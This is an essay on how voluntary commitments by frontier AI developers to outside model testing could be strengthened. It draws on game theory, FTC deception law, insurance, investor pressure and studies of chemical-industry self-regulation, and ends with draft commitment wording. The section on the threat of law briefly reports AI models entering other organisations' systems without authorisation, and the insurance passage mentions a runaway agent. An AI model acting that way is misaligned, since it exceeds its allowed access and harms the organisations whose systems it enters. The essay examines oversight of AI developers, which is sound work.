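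Signing doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. In the illustration, A and B could both promise to open, and each would still gain 1 by secretly staying closed, so the companies need a way to check on one another. They can also make their promises conditional. If A commits to opening once B has opened, A risks nothing if B refuses, and both gain 1 if B accepts. Such a promise has to name the companies and the date. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a pause on condition that others joined, but they named neither the companies nor a date.

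Competition law makes joint action riskier. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety testing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid them for fear of antitrust scrutiny even where the public would clearly benefit. Ee and O'Brien hoped in 2023 that the White House's endorsement of information sharing would ease such worries. The endorsement may have helped, but it does not exempt companies from antitrust law, and a later administration could take a different view.

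### Customers, insurers, investors and courts

Government purchasing could reward companies for committing to more, since an agency can make its contracts conditional on a company opening its systems to independent testing. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied manufacturing firms in China that were certified under ISO management standards. It found that how far they complied in practice depended partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. An agency that asked only for an auditor's signature would therefore probably get little more than the signature. To get more, it would have to read the auditor's report and be willing to cancel the contract.

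Purchasing has less influence over a model that a company never sells, unless the contract covers the company's conduct as well as the product. Officials can also use purchasing to pressure companies for other purposes, as Anthropic's dispute with the defence secretary showed.

There is little direct evidence on whether insurance would lead companies to commit to more testing. In principle, an insurer liable for damage done by a runaway agent could require outside tests before offering cover, or charge less to companies that allow them. Unlike a company hiring its own auditor, the insurer would have a financial reason to reject a lenient tester. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier models have a short history. Insurers might simply exclude the largest risks, and the richest developers could go without cover.

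Investors have the most influence when a company is about to sell shares to the public, because it needs their money and American law makes it liable for materially false statements in its prospectus. That liability is essential to investor pressure, according to Johnston, who examined how markets respond to companies' environmental, health and safety records. If every company has reason to hide bad news and exaggerate good news, markets won't get the information they need. Private certification doesn't solve the problem by itself, because investors still need a reason to believe the certifier. A prospectus is a good place for claims about completed tests but a weaker basis for promises about future ones. Investors may also reward unproven standards. King and Lenox noted in 2000 that some socially responsible funds favored firms that had adopted trade association standards, though there was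 little evidence that the standards worked.

Lawmakers could also offer developers some protection from liability in return for access. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which firms that earn a certificate can delay inspections and possible fines. Similar protection could be a powerful reward for an AI company facing lawsuits, but it would weaken a tool the public needs if the certificate were undeserved. King and Lenox warned that membership of a voluntary programme can already serve as informal insurance, since a company can cite it after an accident as proof that it followed accepted practice. Any protection for AI developers should therefore depend on whether they gave testers the agreed access and repaired the faults the testers found, not just on whether they signed a commitment.

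Public rankings are the cheapest of these incentives. Criticism has led individual companies to act before, as with OpenAI's safe harbor. But a developer whose customers care mostly about price and performance loses little from a bad grade. Rankings of AI companies also depend on what the companies choose to publish. By contrast, American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so outsiders can compare plants without relying on voluntary disclosure.

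### The threat of law

Fear of regulation has started many voluntary programmes. Vidovic and Khanna note that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to get firms to join one. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations had imposed them only in industries that the public and officials saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The AI industry gained that reputation in the summer of 2026. Anthropic alone reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

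Companies also make their own proposals when legislation looks likely. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on June 2, 2026, as Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It proposed "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That same week, President Trump issued his order on testing models' hacking abilities, two members of Congress circulated a draft bill, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The timing doesn't prove that fear of Congress prompted the proposal, and a company that expects a law has an obvious interest in helping to write it.

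The government has also acted without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned. This penalized Anthropic far more than a poor grade in an index would have. But it is a poor way to encourage outside testing, because the government has not published criteria that other developers could follow to avoid the same treatment.

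### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* (2023), the law firm Kelley Drye argued that this power covers the White House commitments. Executives had affirmed the promises in public, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the Privacy Shield rules on sending Europeans' data to the United States.

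The FTC's (1983) policy statement, which still sets out the basic test, lists three things the agency has to show. For example, a developer's website might promise that an independent auditor tests every model before release, when the auditor only read a policy document.

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually deceived. It looks at the overall impression, so a footnote admitting that the auditor ran no tests might not rescue the headline.
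2. A consumer acting reasonably would be misled. If the company sells mainly to banks or software firms, the FTC asks how a reasonable buyer of that kind would understand the claim. Obvious exaggeration doesn't count.
3. The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices about the product. The FTC presumes this for express claims, and usually treats claims about safety as material.

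The website's promise would probably meet all three conditions. The accord is harder to enforce this way. Its signatories did address customers, writing that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public" (quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*). But their promise about auditors is so loose that it would be hard to prove a company had broken it. The clearest case would be a company that announced it had an auditor by the December 31 deadline and had none. A promise about models used only by staff would be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to explain why the promise mattered to people buying a different model. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, no longer misleads new customers about it.

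The FTC would be enforcing the law against deception, which depends on what a company told its customers. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner's objection that the FTC cannot enforce an agreement to which it is not a party therefore does not apply. Their stronger objection is that the 2023 promises had no deadlines or reporting requirements, and their broad language would make it hard to prove that a company had broken them.

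In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC claims that it had placed advertising cookies, small tracking files, on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. The complaint cited, among other statements, Google's claim to belong to an industry group with a self-regulatory code (FTC, 2012). But the fine was for violating an order that Google had accepted the year before in an earlier privacy case. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order, and can then fine the company for breaking it. An AI developer might therefore not be fined the first time it broke a voluntary promise, but the order would make the promise binding.

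The current commission is interested in pursuing deception but cautious about AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April 2026 that cases over false AI claims encourage growth "by targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception", according to DLA Piper (2026). JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* reports that the commission also cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, and now wants concrete facts showing deception before it acts. In a statement proposed in August 2026, the commission took the view that an AI system's wrong answers are not necessarily deceptive, but that a company may deceive people by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A case over a false claim about outside testing would fit that approach well, but a case over the accord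 would concern a document that the president himself signed.

States have nearly identical powers and may be readier to use them. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its own law against deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but it also challenges the company's statements about safety, including one very close to a voluntary commitment. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of its computing power over four years to controlling AI more capable than humans. Florida alleges that it provided only 1% to 2%, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If that is true, the 20% figure makes this promise much easier to prove broken than a general statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court might dismiss as ordinary self-praise.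 The case could also lead companies to leave numbers out of their commitments.

### Lowering the cost of access

The other way to change a company's decision is to make opening cheaper. In the illustration, if the cost falls from 3 to 1.8, the company gains 0.2 from opening even without a reward. Much of the real cost is security, and each developer now pays separately to vet evaluators, prepare computers and negotiate contracts. A secure testing site shared by several companies would spread that expense, and one set of vetted evaluators could work under one standard contract.

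CAISI already serves several developers as a shared evaluator, but a company that hands over an unreleased model needs to know who will run the evaluator next year. Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May 2026, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By November the centre again had no permanent director.

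Developers could also pool money and staff for joint tests. According to an article in Lawfare, such collaboration could reduce risk more than small improvements at individual companies, and the companies would still compete on their particular strengths. Sharing evaluators would help too, because they are scarce. But a shared evaluator would know every rival's secrets, so a single leak would do more damage. Sharing would not reduce the harm a company suffers from a bad result, which may be what worries companies most, and could even increase it by making companies easier to compare.

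### Voluntary programmes in other industries

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation on a large scale. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the industry collapsed. In 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and required its members, about 180 companies, to adopt it. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

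According to King and Lenox, the codes required little. Companies had to reduce waste continually, but the association did not specify by how much, so a programme to save office paper could qualify. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

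To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987, three years before the programme's first full year, to 1996, six years after it. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. They then looked at which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members, using a model that allowed for lasting differences between companies.

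Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, which makes sense if they had the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that he doubted such programmes because joining cost little and nothing enforced the rules. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three recurring difficulties: poor performers join to improve their image, members neglect duties that nobody checks, and companies outside the programme benefit without contributing.

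Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment. The study also covers only the programme's early years. The industry later made compliance and auditing mandatory for members, which Chemical Processing called remarkable for a scheme that may have begun as a defence against regulation. Voluntary programmes can therefore become stricter, although this one took years to do so.

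As in early Responsible Care, companies that sign the accord set their own internal standards and have no agreed way to discipline one another. The accord's text goes further by requiring an outside auditor. It also has six signatories instead of 180, which should make it easier for them to watch each other. But AI has no counterpart to the emissions data that let King and Lenox check the members' claims. They also left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance, so their results can't show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely, and many supporters of AI testing fear rare disasters most.

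In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) compared commitments to self-regulate with later compliance at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

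Threatening AI companies with a law may get them to sign commitments, but Short and Toffel's results suggest that regular inspection does more to make companies keep them. No American regulator has yet inspected frontier developers the way environmental agencies inspect factories. The nearest comparison may be nuclear power, where the industry's own institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator. In one of those cases, King and Lenox report, the regulator then did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. An industry body for AI could not prompt a shutdown this way until some official had the power to act on its reports.

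### Draft wording for a stronger commitment

A company willing to go beyond the accord could adopt a commitment along these lines:

1. **Scope.** "We will open to outside testing every generative model that we train with more than 10^26 computing operations, and every major update to it. This applies whether we sell the model, limit it to approved customers or use it only inside the company."
2. **Access.** "A body that we do not control will choose at least two evaluators. We will give them the version we plan to use or release, a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, its log-probabilities, at least one layer of its activations, and the full results of our own safety tests."
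3. **Timing.** "Evaluators will have at least 20 business days with each model before we release it or let more than 100 employees use it. If we change its safeguards afterwards, they may test it again."
4. **Publication.** "Evaluators will publish their conclusions within 60 days of finishing. We may remove evidence that would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, but we may not remove or rewrite a conclusion. Evaluators may describe what we removed and how it affects their findings."
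5. **Notice of withdrawal.** "We will announce any weakening of this commitment 180 days in advance and give our reasons. The old terms will continue to apply to every model whose training began before the announcement. Customers may rely on this statement."

The computing threshold matches California's law, so the largest developers already have to track it. It would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power, so a careful company could also include any model that performs as well as one already covered. The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice. The limit of 100 employees and the periods of 60 and 180 days are starting points for negotiation, but the commitment needs specific numbers so that people can tell whether the company has kept it.

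The last sentence of the fifth clause would help a regulator argue that the promise influenced buyers, so the company's lawyers would probably want to delete that sentence first. The whole commitment would also cost much more than the accord, and few companies are likely to adopt it alone without a reward such as a purchasing rule. A company afraid of being the only adopter could make the terms take effect only once a named group of rivals has adopted them, and set a date after which it will decide whether to go ahead anyway.

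Anthropic already gives METR most of the access that the second clause would require, but Anthropic chose METR as its tester. The publication clause would still let Anthropic remove much of the evidence it cut from METR's October assessment, if that evidence contained real trade secrets. The withdrawal clause would have changed more. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Under the clause, it would have had to announce that plan by late August 2025, and any model already in training would have stayed under the old rule.
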